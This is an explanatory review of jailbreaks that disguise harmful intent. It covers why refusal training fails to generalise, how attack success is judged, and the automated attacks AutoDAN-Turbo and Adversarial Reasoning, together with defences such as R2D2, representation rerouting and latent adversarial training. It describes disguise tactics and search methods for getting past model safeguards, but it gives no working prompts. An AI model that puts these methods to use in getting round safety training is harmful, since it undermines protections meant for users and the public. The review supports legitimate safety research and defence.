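# Jailbreaks that hide their intent, and why safety training fails to generalise to them

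## What a disguised jailbreak is, and what safety training teaches

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse most open requests for help with a crime or a weapon. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, users began sharing prompts that got round these refusals. Many of these prompts still contain the harmful request, but in an unusual form, hidden inside a story, a scholarly exercise or a cipher.

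Disguising a harmful request can make a model much more likely to answer it unsafely. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from a public test set in a literary or scholarly style, keeping the aim of each unchanged. They then gave both versions to 31 current models. The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the plain requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones. The reason safety training works so much better on the plain requests lies in how developers make a chat model.

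### From text predictor to assistant

A developer first pretrains a neural network on an enormous amount of text, teaching it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of models whose data and code the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text in almost any register, in many languages and in computer code, but does not reliably give useful responses. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because questions often appear in lists on web pages.

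In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This approach comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

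Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. The contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm used the scores to shift the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

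Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the preference stage, a shorter method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO also learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward function, there is an equation for the model that best satisfies it while staying near the starting model. Rearranging that equation expresses the reward in terms of the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model each give to an answer. The developer can then train the model directly to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

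### What refusal training adds

This procedure teaches a model to refuse only if the examples include refusals. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed users' instructions, even when doing so could cause harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Refusal training uses harmful requests paired with short, direct refusals. In SFT, the model learns to imitate the refusal. In DPO, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes it, the refusal is the preferred answer and a harmful text is the rejected one. Such examples are a small part of the training data. In the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts, or 4%, are safety prompts. Nearly half of these come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that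 includes disguised requests, so at least one current training recipe no longer relies on plain requests alone.

A small part of training is enough to teach a model to refuse openly harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive stages of training with SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse. The base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time. After SFT for the Instruct version, the rate fell to 3.0%. It rose again with DPO, and was 3.9% in the finished Instruct model. On a second set, AILuminate, the rates for the base, SFT and finished models were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. This model therefore learned to refuse by imitating examples during SFT, and it lost a little of that in the later stages, which serve many aims besides safety.

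Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, found that the same tuning that made attacks less successful increased over-refusal.

### The library assistant

Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant and tells it never to reveal the ending of a novel. The staff train it on a few hundred direct questions about endings, each paired with a refusal. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. The reader then asks for a short essay on how the last scene resolves the book's theme of guilt, and the assistant writes a good one that names the murderer.

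The core intent is the request that remains once the disguise is removed, in this case "tell me how it ends". The disguise is everything that hides that request, in this case the essay. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same distinction in symbols. A request *x* has an underlying task *z(x)* and a surface *n(x)*, which is its wording and framing. A disguise *τ* turns an unsafe request *S* into *τ(S)*, which has a new surface but the same task, so *z(τ(S)) = z(S)*. A model with robust safety would treat *τ(S)* the same way it treats *S*, but the library assistant does not.

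The equation is an idealisation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Some readers who ask for the essay actually want an essay. The library's rule still applies to them, but in real cases it can be hard to tell whether a prompt hides a forbidden request or makes a different, legitimate one. If a developer mistakes a legitimate request for a disguised one, the result is over-refusal.

The essay request is also out of distribution (OOD), which for jailbreaks means unlike the prompts in the model's safety training. Pretraining included thousands of ordinary essay questions about novels, but the assistant was never trained on one paired with a refusal. Wang and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They trained models on 2,500 openly unsafe requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks among them, so that every disguised test prompt would be OOD for that stage.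 *Direct Preference Optimization* lists how well preference training carries over to OOD prompts as a question for future work.

### Kinds of disguise

A rough sorting of disguises goes by what the attacker changes.

An attacker may disguise the situation by giving the model a character to play, or by presenting the request as part of a game or a piece of fiction. Galisai and colleagues note that settings that seem low-risk, such as games and simulations, make models more likely to set their restrictions aside. Our library reader might ask the assistant to speak as the novelist at a book club. An attacker may instead use persuasion, giving the model a reason to comply, such as an appeal to sympathy or a claim of urgent need. The reader might claim to be a teacher whose class starts in ten minutes.

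Other disguises change the wording of a request but keep its meaning. Changing the tense can be enough, and *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) examines the past tense. Other disguises of this kind change the style or genre, as the library essay does. Galisai and colleagues tried five styles or genres, and requests recast as a theological dispute succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 37% for those hidden in a stream-of-consciousness memoir.

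Encoding rewrites the request in a cipher, Morse code or a language that few people write online. This can work only on a model that can read the result. Splitting breaks the request into parts that look harmless one at a time. The library reader, for example, asks who stays behind after the last dinner, then whose glove the inspector finds, and works out the rest alone.

Real jailbreak prompts seldom use only one kind of disguise. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in nearly 17,000 jailbreak prompts from logs of public conversations with chatbots. It found about 105,000 uses of a tactic, or about six per prompt, which fell into 5,688 distinct clusters. A list of five kinds can't cover that variety, and no developer could write training examples for every cluster by hand.

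A separate family of attacks leaves the harmful request in plain view and appends a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. In the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program uses a model's internals to calculate changes to the string, and repeats this until the model is likely to comply. The resulting prompts do not look like language. *WildTeaming at Scale* measures this by perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. Successful GCG prompts against the model Vicuna-7B had a perplexity of about 4,063, compared with 8.65 for successful prompts that combined tactics from real users. Encoded requests can look just as strange, but they have a meaning that the model can recover. Because a GCG string has no such meaning, its success reveals little about whether a model can recognise a harmful aim in unfamiliar words.

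### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered the explanation from which most later work starts. They proposed two causes.

Wei and colleagues called the first of these competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay within safety limits, and an attacker can write a prompt that brings these aims into conflict. The attacker usually adds a harmless-looking requirement about the form of the reply, so that a refusal would break an instruction or produce improbable text. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the part of each attack that was supposed to create the conflict. On GPT-4, an attack that dictated a compliant opening for the reply worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests, but only 6% when the opening was replaced with a neutral greeting. An attack that forbade the usual wording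 of refusals worked on 25%, and reversing its rules reduced that to zero. Each request accounts for about three percentage points, so the figures are imprecise, but both comparisons support the explanation.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand and act on some prompts that are very unlike any it was trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested requests written in Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters and digits, with answers also in Base64. These requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable, with 3% succeeding and 91% of outcomes unclear, because it mostly could not read the prompts. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, since safety training has to cover every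 new ability.

In related work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that their model could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. They considered this good news. But if instruction-following generalises that easily and refusal does not, the model can follow a disguised request that it would refuse if the request were stated plainly.

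The library example illustrates mismatched generalisation, though I would not call it a pure case. The reader set no conditions on the reply and did not challenge the rule. The assistant knew the ending and how to write essays, but nothing in its training connected essays with the rule about endings.

An essay about a last scene is poor if it leaves out what happens, so an assistant with long practice in writing good essays is somewhat inclined to include every detail. Galisai and colleagues still used both of Wei's causes in 2026, and built their rewritten prompts to exploit the two together.

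One experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale* nearly isolates the mismatch. The team fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model on general instructions plus different kinds of safety data, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Safety data in training | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| Plain harmful requests only | 5.0% | 58.2% |
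| Disguised harmful requests only | 32.1% | 1.0% |
| Plain and disguised, harmful and harmless | 3.1% | 1.7% |

Training on plain harmful requests stopped nearly all plain attacks but barely reduced the success of disguised ones. Training on disguised requests, shown in the third row, did not generalise well to plain ones either. That model also refused 54.8% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the style. In the last row, disguised attacks rarely succeeded, but the disguised test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts. On a collection of jailbreak templates from another source, 14.0% of attacks on the fully trained model still succeeded.

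Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they described their evidence for the two causes as indirect. Both remain hypotheses about training, and they call for different remedies. Wider safety data should help with a mismatch, but much less where a model has already learned the relevant refusals and another objective outweighs them.

### How researchers count a success

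All these percentages depend on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides the attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate usually counts requests, not attacks. If an attacker makes fifty attempts at one request and the judge counts only one answer as successful, the request still counts as a success. Some studies allow one attempt per request and others allow hundreds, which is one reason researchers dispute comparisons between published rates.

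The simplest judge is a program that searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and calls everything else a success. Galisai and colleagues used a panel of three language models with a majority vote, and sent doubtful cases to people. Other judges grade quality as well. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring scheme, has a judge decide whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rate it from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (*s*) and how convincing (*c*). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula:

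score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but gets the lowest marks for specificity and persuasiveness. An answer with 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

Three sets of requests recur in this research. AdvBench, from 2023, is a collection of plain harmful requests. Many are near-duplicates, so Nguyen and colleagues, like others before them, used a subset of 50. HarmBench contains standard, contextual and copyright requests, and includes a judge, a classifier that checks whether an answer sufficiently addresses the original request. WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, contains about 262,000 plain and disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, with answers. Its separate test set has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and a smaller number of disguised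 harmless ones (250 in the original paper, 210 in the version described in the 2025 *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). The harmless prompts test for over-refusal.

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can meet a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

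1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.01, a model refuses 99 times in 100, but 90 tries give the attacker about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues, who work through this example, add that the formula may not apply to an adaptive attack, in which each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. An adaptive attacker does not have to rely on luck. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, automates the search for new disguises.

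## AutoDAN-Turbo: automated search for new disguises

People invented most of the early disguises. Someone tried a role-play or a cipher on a chatbot, it worked, and researchers then built it into an attack. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024; published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) designed *AutoDAN-Turbo* to discover disguises by itself, starting with an empty list of tactics. They saw two limits in attacks that relied on a ready-made list: it held only what its designers had thought of, and most attacks used one tactic at a time.

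### How the search works

An attacker model writes a prompt for a harmful request, and the target model answers. A scorer model rates how harmful the answer is. When one attempt scores higher than another, another model compares the two prompts and describes what changed. AutoDAN-Turbo stores that description and offers it to the attacker model in later attempts, alone or with others. Liu and colleagues call each stored description a strategy, and define a strategy solely as added text that raises the score. The program uses only the target's written replies, so it can attack closed commercial models as well as open ones.

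A reader using the library assistant could do the same with a notebook. She asks for the ending in a hundred ways, notes which changes of wording brought the assistant closer to naming the murderer, and lends the notebook to a friend who wants the ending of another novel.

The notes may be wrong about why one prompt worked better than another, because two prompts usually differ in several ways and the model that compares them may pick the wrong one as the cause. Such errors do little harm to the attack, since later attempts test each strategy again. They matter more to anyone who reads the collection as a catalogue of the target's weaknesses.

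A developer finishes a safety dataset before the attack starts, and the search tends to produce prompts outside it. Prompts that resemble the dataset are refused and score low, so the search moves towards wording that the target did not learn to refuse. It needs no access to the dataset to do this. If the developer then trains on the successful prompts, an attacker can run the search again on the new model. Training against one family of attacks also gives limited protection from another. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 83.4% of requests against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG strings.

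*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), by another team, trained a model to check its draft answer for safety and then ran the official AutoDAN-Turbo code against it. The training made the attack much less effective. However, the team had built the collection of strategies on a different model, so the program could not learn new ones from the defended model.

AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies are not all new, since users already knew some of them, such as role-play, in 2022. The full runs ended with 73 strategies when the small model Gemma-7B was the attacker and 56 when the larger Llama-3-70B was, far fewer than the thousands of clusters in *WildTeaming at Scale*. The program contributes less by inventing strategies than by finding, without help, which ones work on a given target and how to combine them.

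### The results of 2024

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on eight main target models, using the 400 text requests in HarmBench, and compared it with five other methods. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, have an attacker model revise its prompt after each reply, but don't keep a collection of strategies. PAP uses 40 persuasion techniques compiled by people, and Rainbow Teaming uses eight predefined strategies. The fifth method computes GCG strings on open models and tries them on other models.

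HarmBench's classifier judged the attacks. It was a different model from the scorer that guided the search, which counts in the study's favour. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found that several earlier papers had judged attacks by the same measure the attacks were optimising, so an attack could score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

The table gives the ASR in per cent for AutoDAN-Turbo, with each of its two attacker models, and for the runner-up.

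| Target model | Rainbow Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo (Gemma-7B attacking) | AutoDAN-Turbo (Llama-3-70B attacking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8 | 36.6 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.2 | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 20.3 | 42.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.7 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 24.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.2 | 63.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 59.3 | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4-1106-turbo | 51.7 | 83.8 | 88.5 |
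| Average | 33.1 | 56.4 | 57.7 |

The AutoDAN-Turbo abstract reports an average success rate 74.3% higher than the baselines. This is a relative increase, from 33.1% to 57.7%, or 24.6 percentage points. The gap varied widely between target models. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, it was under five points on Gemini Pro and nearly 43 on Llama-3-70B itself.

GPT-4-1106-turbo, the most capable target, was also the most vulnerable. The Llama 2 models were the most resistant, and the attack's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version was at most 36.6% in these main tests. Meta had trained these models over several rounds against attacks written by people. Mazeika and colleagues had already found, using other attacks, that robustness differed far more between model families than between sizes within a family, and they concluded that training data and methods matter more than scale.

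The paper gives two ASRs for Gemma-7B attacking GPT-4-1106-turbo, 83.8% in the main results and 73.8% in a later table that tests whether adding seven human-designed strategies helps. The discrepancy does not affect the headline average of 57.7%, which comes from the other attacker model, but it leaves the result of the later test unclear. Adding the human strategies partway through the run gave an ASR of 81.9%, which is a gain of 8.1 points if the starting figure was 73.8% and a loss of 1.9 points if it was 83.8%. With Llama-3-70B attacking, the same addition raised the ASR from 88.5% to 93.4%, and both tables agree on the starting figure.

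AutoDAN-Turbo's lead over rival methods grew with the number of queries. Liu and colleagues compared it with three of them on seven targets, giving each method the same number of queries. At ten queries per request, AutoDAN-Turbo was at most about five points ahead of the best rival, and it was slightly behind on Llama-2-13B. The rivals stopped improving at about 25 queries, but AutoDAN-Turbo continued to improve, and by 125 queries it led by between 17 and 39 points. Once the collection existed, a successful attack took an average of 6.7 queries, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP, but that count excludes the queries used to build the collection.

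More seriously, Liu and colleagues built the collection on the same 400 text requests they used for the test. The program had worked through all of them five times before the final round. HarmBench sets aside 100 of its 510 requests for development and forbids tuning an attack on the other 410. The competing attacks got the same total number of attempts, which makes the comparison fairer, but they could not use what they learned on one request for another.

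These results come from tests on models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often the same attack would work today. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, could not reproduce some published success rates for the attacks in its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), and suggests newer models may be less susceptible.

### How useful the answers were

Liu and colleagues also scored the answers with StrongREJECT, and the result looks much less dramatic. On a scale from 0 to 1, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25 and Rainbow Teaming averaged 0.13.

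The two judges apply different standards. HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request asked, even if the content is wrong, so a request for a malicious program can succeed with code that does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure a model's safety training separately from its competence. StrongREJECT, by contrast, gives low marks to vague or unconvincing answers.

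If StrongREJECT gave zero to every answer that HarmBench counted as a failure, the remaining 57.7% must have averaged 0.25 / 0.577, or about 0.43. In the StrongREJECT formula, that corresponds to marks of about 2.7 out of 5 for both specificity and persuasiveness. On this assumption, the typical success was a middling answer. The same rough calculation gives 0.39 for Rainbow Teaming, so AutoDAN-Turbo's additional successes did not come from emptier answers.

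Disguise itself may lower the quality of an answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested this with 37 jailbreak methods in two experiments designed to exclude the effect of refusals. They gave disguised harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions in the same disguises. In both tests, the disguises that best overcame refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers. AutoDAN-Turbo was not among the 37, and some of its targets were small models that might have answered poorly anyway, so disguise is a likely but unproven explanation of the low score. The StrongREJECT judge was one of the two strongest of the six automated judges that *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared with human labels.

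The low score is little reassurance about current models. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that PAIR cut a Llama model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems by more than 80%. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using harmless biology questions, found that more capable models lost less accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost very little under nearly all the attacks when it reasoned at full length. Accuracy still tended to fall on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning.

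### Disguises that work on several models

To test whether strategies work on other models, Liu and colleagues built a collection of 21 using Llama-2-7B as both attacker and target, then used it on other targets without changing it. The ASR was 27.5% on Llama-2-7B and higher on all six of the others, from 31.8% on Llama-2-13B to 48.0% on Gemini Pro. Changing the attacker model often raised the ASR further. On Llama-3-8B, the 21 strategies succeeded 39.2% of the time when Llama-2-7B wrote the prompts and 53.0% when Gemini Pro did. Letting the collection grow during the new attacks added less than five percentage points in every case.

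The strategies were fixed in this test, but the attacker model still wrote new prompts for each target and adjusted them to its replies. Liu and colleagues do not report how well the same attacker would have done without any strategies, so part of the 48.0% may reflect Gemini Pro's vulnerability to any persistent attacker.

They also tried the full collections on harmful requests from four other datasets, and the ASR fell by less than 4%. This largely answers the worry about testing on familiar requests, since the ASR of an attack that had only memorised what worked for those 400 should have dropped much further. The new requests were still somewhat similar to the old ones, because some came from AdvBench, on which Mazeika and colleagues had partly modelled HarmBench's standard requests. A follow-up, *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025), kept the published collection but searched more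 widely at each step, which raised the ASR from 68.9% to 84.5% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 21.2% to 33.7% on OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini.

Meta and Google trained their models separately, yet a tactic learned on one company's model can work on the other's. Mismatched generalisation offers a simple explanation. If developers pretrain on much the same web text and then teach refusal with similar plain requests, their safety training will leave similar gaps.

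Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that the cause is more fundamental than gaps in safety training. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similarly each pair of models represents text internally. For each harmless prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest internal representations in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. In every pair with a large overlap, a jailbreak's strength against one model was a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. How well it predicted this varied among pairs with a small overlap.

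That is only a correlation, and models that represent text alike may also have had similar safety training. To address this objection, Angell and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. They mixed in the first model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing plain harmful requests, and never showed it how the other model responded to anything harmful. In one of three such pairs, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it had imitated.

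Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks do not succeed merely because safety training fails to generalise out of distribution, and that the models' representations are responsible. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. How far refusal generalises from the training examples must depend on which prompts a model represents as similar, so two models with similar representations could receive different safety data and still fail on the same disguises. On that reading, Wei and colleagues' explanation still holds in a more specific form, in which representations determine where safety training fails to generalise. Neither version directly explains AutoDAN-Turbo's transfer results, because Liu and colleagues did not measure how similar their models were.

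### The Claude exception

In a wider comparison of 29 models, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 76.2% of requests. That average includes several models with little safety training, such as Zephyr, which complied with 65.8% of plain requests. The attack was much less successful against Anthropic's Claude models, with rates of 14.5% for Claude 1, 3.0% for Claude 2 and 1.6% for Claude 2.1. Claude 2.1 complied with 2.0% of plain requests, so the disguises did not help the attacker. The difference between those two rates is about two answers out of 400.

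Better safety training is one possible reason. Another is that these tests covered filters as well as the model. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the interface to the Claude models included filters that users could not switch off, whereas the GPT-4 interface had none, as far as they knew. A filter that checks the answer can detect harmful content however the request was worded, and it need not share the weaknesses of the model it protects.

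Filters can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini Pro's interface also had them and the attack still succeeded there on 66.3% of requests, though Anthropic's filters may have been stricter. Early Claude models also didn't resist every disguise, since Wei and colleagues had sometimes got past Claude v1.3 with Base64. An outside researcher who received a refusal from Claude 2.1 could not tell how much it was due to the model rather than the filter.

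## Adversarial Reasoning: search guided by a graded signal

AutoDAN-Turbo relies on the target's written replies, which help little when the target gives the same refusal every time. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also measures how close the target came to complying. The researchers tested it on several models trained specifically to resist jailbreaks, so their results also indicate how well that training works against it.

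### What a graded signal adds

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it might write. Two prompts can produce the same refusal even though the chance of a compliant reply was one in a million after the first and one in a thousand after the second. This difference is visible only in the probabilities, which Adversarial Reasoning uses to rank its attempts. Language models then use the ranking to guide new attempts. GCG relies on the same kind of measure, but Adversarial Reasoning produces readable prompts, as PAIR and TAP do.

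The library reader with the notebook has the same difficulty. If the assistant refuses all hundred versions of her question in the same words, her notes contain nothing she can use. If she had a gauge showing how close each version came to getting the murderer's name, she could improve on the best of them, even if all hundred had failed.

A graded signal matters most against models that nearly always refuse. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a hundred attempts give the attacker about thirty successes to compare with the failures. If the chance is 0.1%, all hundred fail about 90% of the time. An attacker who sees only whether each attempt worked will then usually have nothing to guide the search, while a graded signal still shows which failures came closer to success.

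Sabbaghi and colleagues describe earlier attacks as relying on yes-or-no feedback, which slightly oversimplifies them. AutoDAN-Turbo also uses graded scores, although identical refusals get the same score.

Adversarial Reasoning kept succeeding in later rounds, which fits the argument. On Llama-2-7B, 37% of its successes came after the third round of attempts, compared with 11% of PAIR's when PAIR had the same number of rounds. On a version of Llama-3-8B with extra protection, 57% of Adversarial Reasoning's successes came after the third round. The signal also partly made up for a weak attacker model. Against the ordinary Llama-3-8B, Adversarial Reasoning succeeded on 64% of requests with a weaker attacker, while PAIR and TAP succeeded on 20% and 18%. With a stronger attacker, the rates were 88%, 66% and 76%.

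The measure is only a rough guide, because it tracks one expected opening of a compliant answer. On the protected Llama-3-8B, it never reached the values seen on the ordinary model, and some successful replies opened with a refusal before complying. Successful attempts still had better values on average than failed ones, so the measure could rank attempts usefully, which is all the search needs.

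### Results on open and closed models

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the attack on 50 of HarmBench's standard requests, using HarmBench's judge and checking every apparent success by hand. The hand check guards against false positives from the judge, but with so few requests, each one changes the success rate by two percentage points. The attack succeeded on 60% of requests against Llama-2-7B and 88% against Llama-3-8B. The team could not get AutoDAN-Turbo's official code to work properly. The rates they list for it, 36% and 62%, are close to those Liu and colleagues published for the full 400 requests, so they do not directly compare the two attacks on the same 50.

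The attack needs the target's probabilities, which the team could not get from closed models, so they developed prompts on open models and then tried them on other models. The prompts succeeded on 56% of requests against OpenAI's o1-preview, 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% against a newly released DeepSeek model. The team tried many prompts per request; with only one, the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was never above 4%. They ran no other attack on the DeepSeek model, so the 100% may reflect weak safety training as much as the strength of this attack. Newer models have since superseded all of these.

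### Three ways to train for resistance

Three training methods matter here, and they differ in what the model practises resisting.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) alongside HarmBench. It trains a model against GCG strings, using a pool of 180 attacks that a program keeps updating as the model changes. If *x* is an attack, *t* is the compliant opening it aims for and *r* is a refusal, the training reduces the sum of two penalties:

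−log(1 − *p*(*t* | *x*)) − log *p*(*r* | *x*)

The first penalty grows as the compliant opening becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. A third term preserves ordinary conversational ability. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the finished 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B. Robustness to PAIR and TAP improved less, and Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training might need to include several different kinds of attack.

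The main technique in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is representation rerouting (RR), which changes a model's representations, the lists of numbers that encode text inside the network. For harmful text, RR trains the new representation to point at right angles to the old one, so that the model can no longer use it to continue the harmful answer. For harmless text, RR keeps the new representation as close as possible to the old one. An answer that starts to become harmful should then break down, whatever prompt produced it. Zou and colleagues call RR an alternative to adversarial training because it trains on harmful answers rather than particular attacks.

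Latent adversarial training (LAT) simulates the attack inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) add a small change *δ* to a model's internal state *h* while it reads a harmful request. They choose *δ*, within a size limit, to make a harmful answer as likely as possible, then train the model to refuse in the state *h* + *δ*. LAT takes less compute because it doesn't require writing attack prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues report that R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the network as their version of LAT.

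### Strings failed where readable prompts worked

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested R2D2 and two RR models, but not LAT. The table gives the ASR in per cent. GCG and the random-search attack, which adds a string to a ready-made template, produce prompts that are at least partly meaningless. The other two attacks produce readable prompts.

| Target model | GCG | Template with random search | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
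|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 48 | 48 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44 | 100 | 76 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 2 | 0 | 32 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B with RR | 6 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 12 | 100 | 100 |

R2D2 is the clearest case of safety training that did not generalise. The model was trained against unreadable strings and resisted them, but readable prompts that disguised their intent succeeded every time. Adversarial Reasoning drove its graded signal on R2D2 to the best possible value, which means the model became almost certain to begin with the kind of compliant opening that its training penalised. TAP also reached 100% success without using the model's probabilities, so this failure has more to do with the kind of prompt than with the graded signal.

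R2D2 was also an easy target in that Mazeika and colleagues built it from a base model, without the broader safety training that Meta gave its Llama chat models. Zou and colleagues found that it complied with 16.5% of plain harmful requests. Its results may therefore understate how well training on strings would work in a model that already refused well.

RR did better, cutting the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 88% to 44% and nearly eliminating success by the string attacks. The graded signal seems to have mattered more here, though the evidence is uneven. Adversarial Reasoning beat TAP by 15 requests out of 50 on the Mistral model but by only six on Llama-3-8B, and chance could account for much of that smaller gap.

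These rates are still far above those Zou and colleagues first reported. Their RR version of Llama-3-8B complied an average of 3.8% of the time across plain requests and nine kinds of attack. They argued that RR should work against unseen attacks because the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the prompt that elicited it. But when they trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model best resisted attacks in categories close to its own. This suggests that RR also depends on coverage, but of harmful answers instead of harmful requests.

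Adversarial Reasoning succeeded on one of 50 requests (2%) against Cygnet, a model that combines RR with other controls on representations. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute this to a strict safety filter that blocked almost all their attempts. As with the early Claude models, the result is for a protected system, so it can't be credited to training alone.

### What a fixed test misses

RR and LAT rarely failed in a different kind of test. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, gave 50 persuasive prompts to three versions of Llama-3-8B. The ordinary version answered 32% of them unsafely, the RR version 4% (two prompts) and the LAT version 2% (one prompt). By contrast, Adversarial Reasoning succeeded against an RR version of the same model on 22 of 50 requests.

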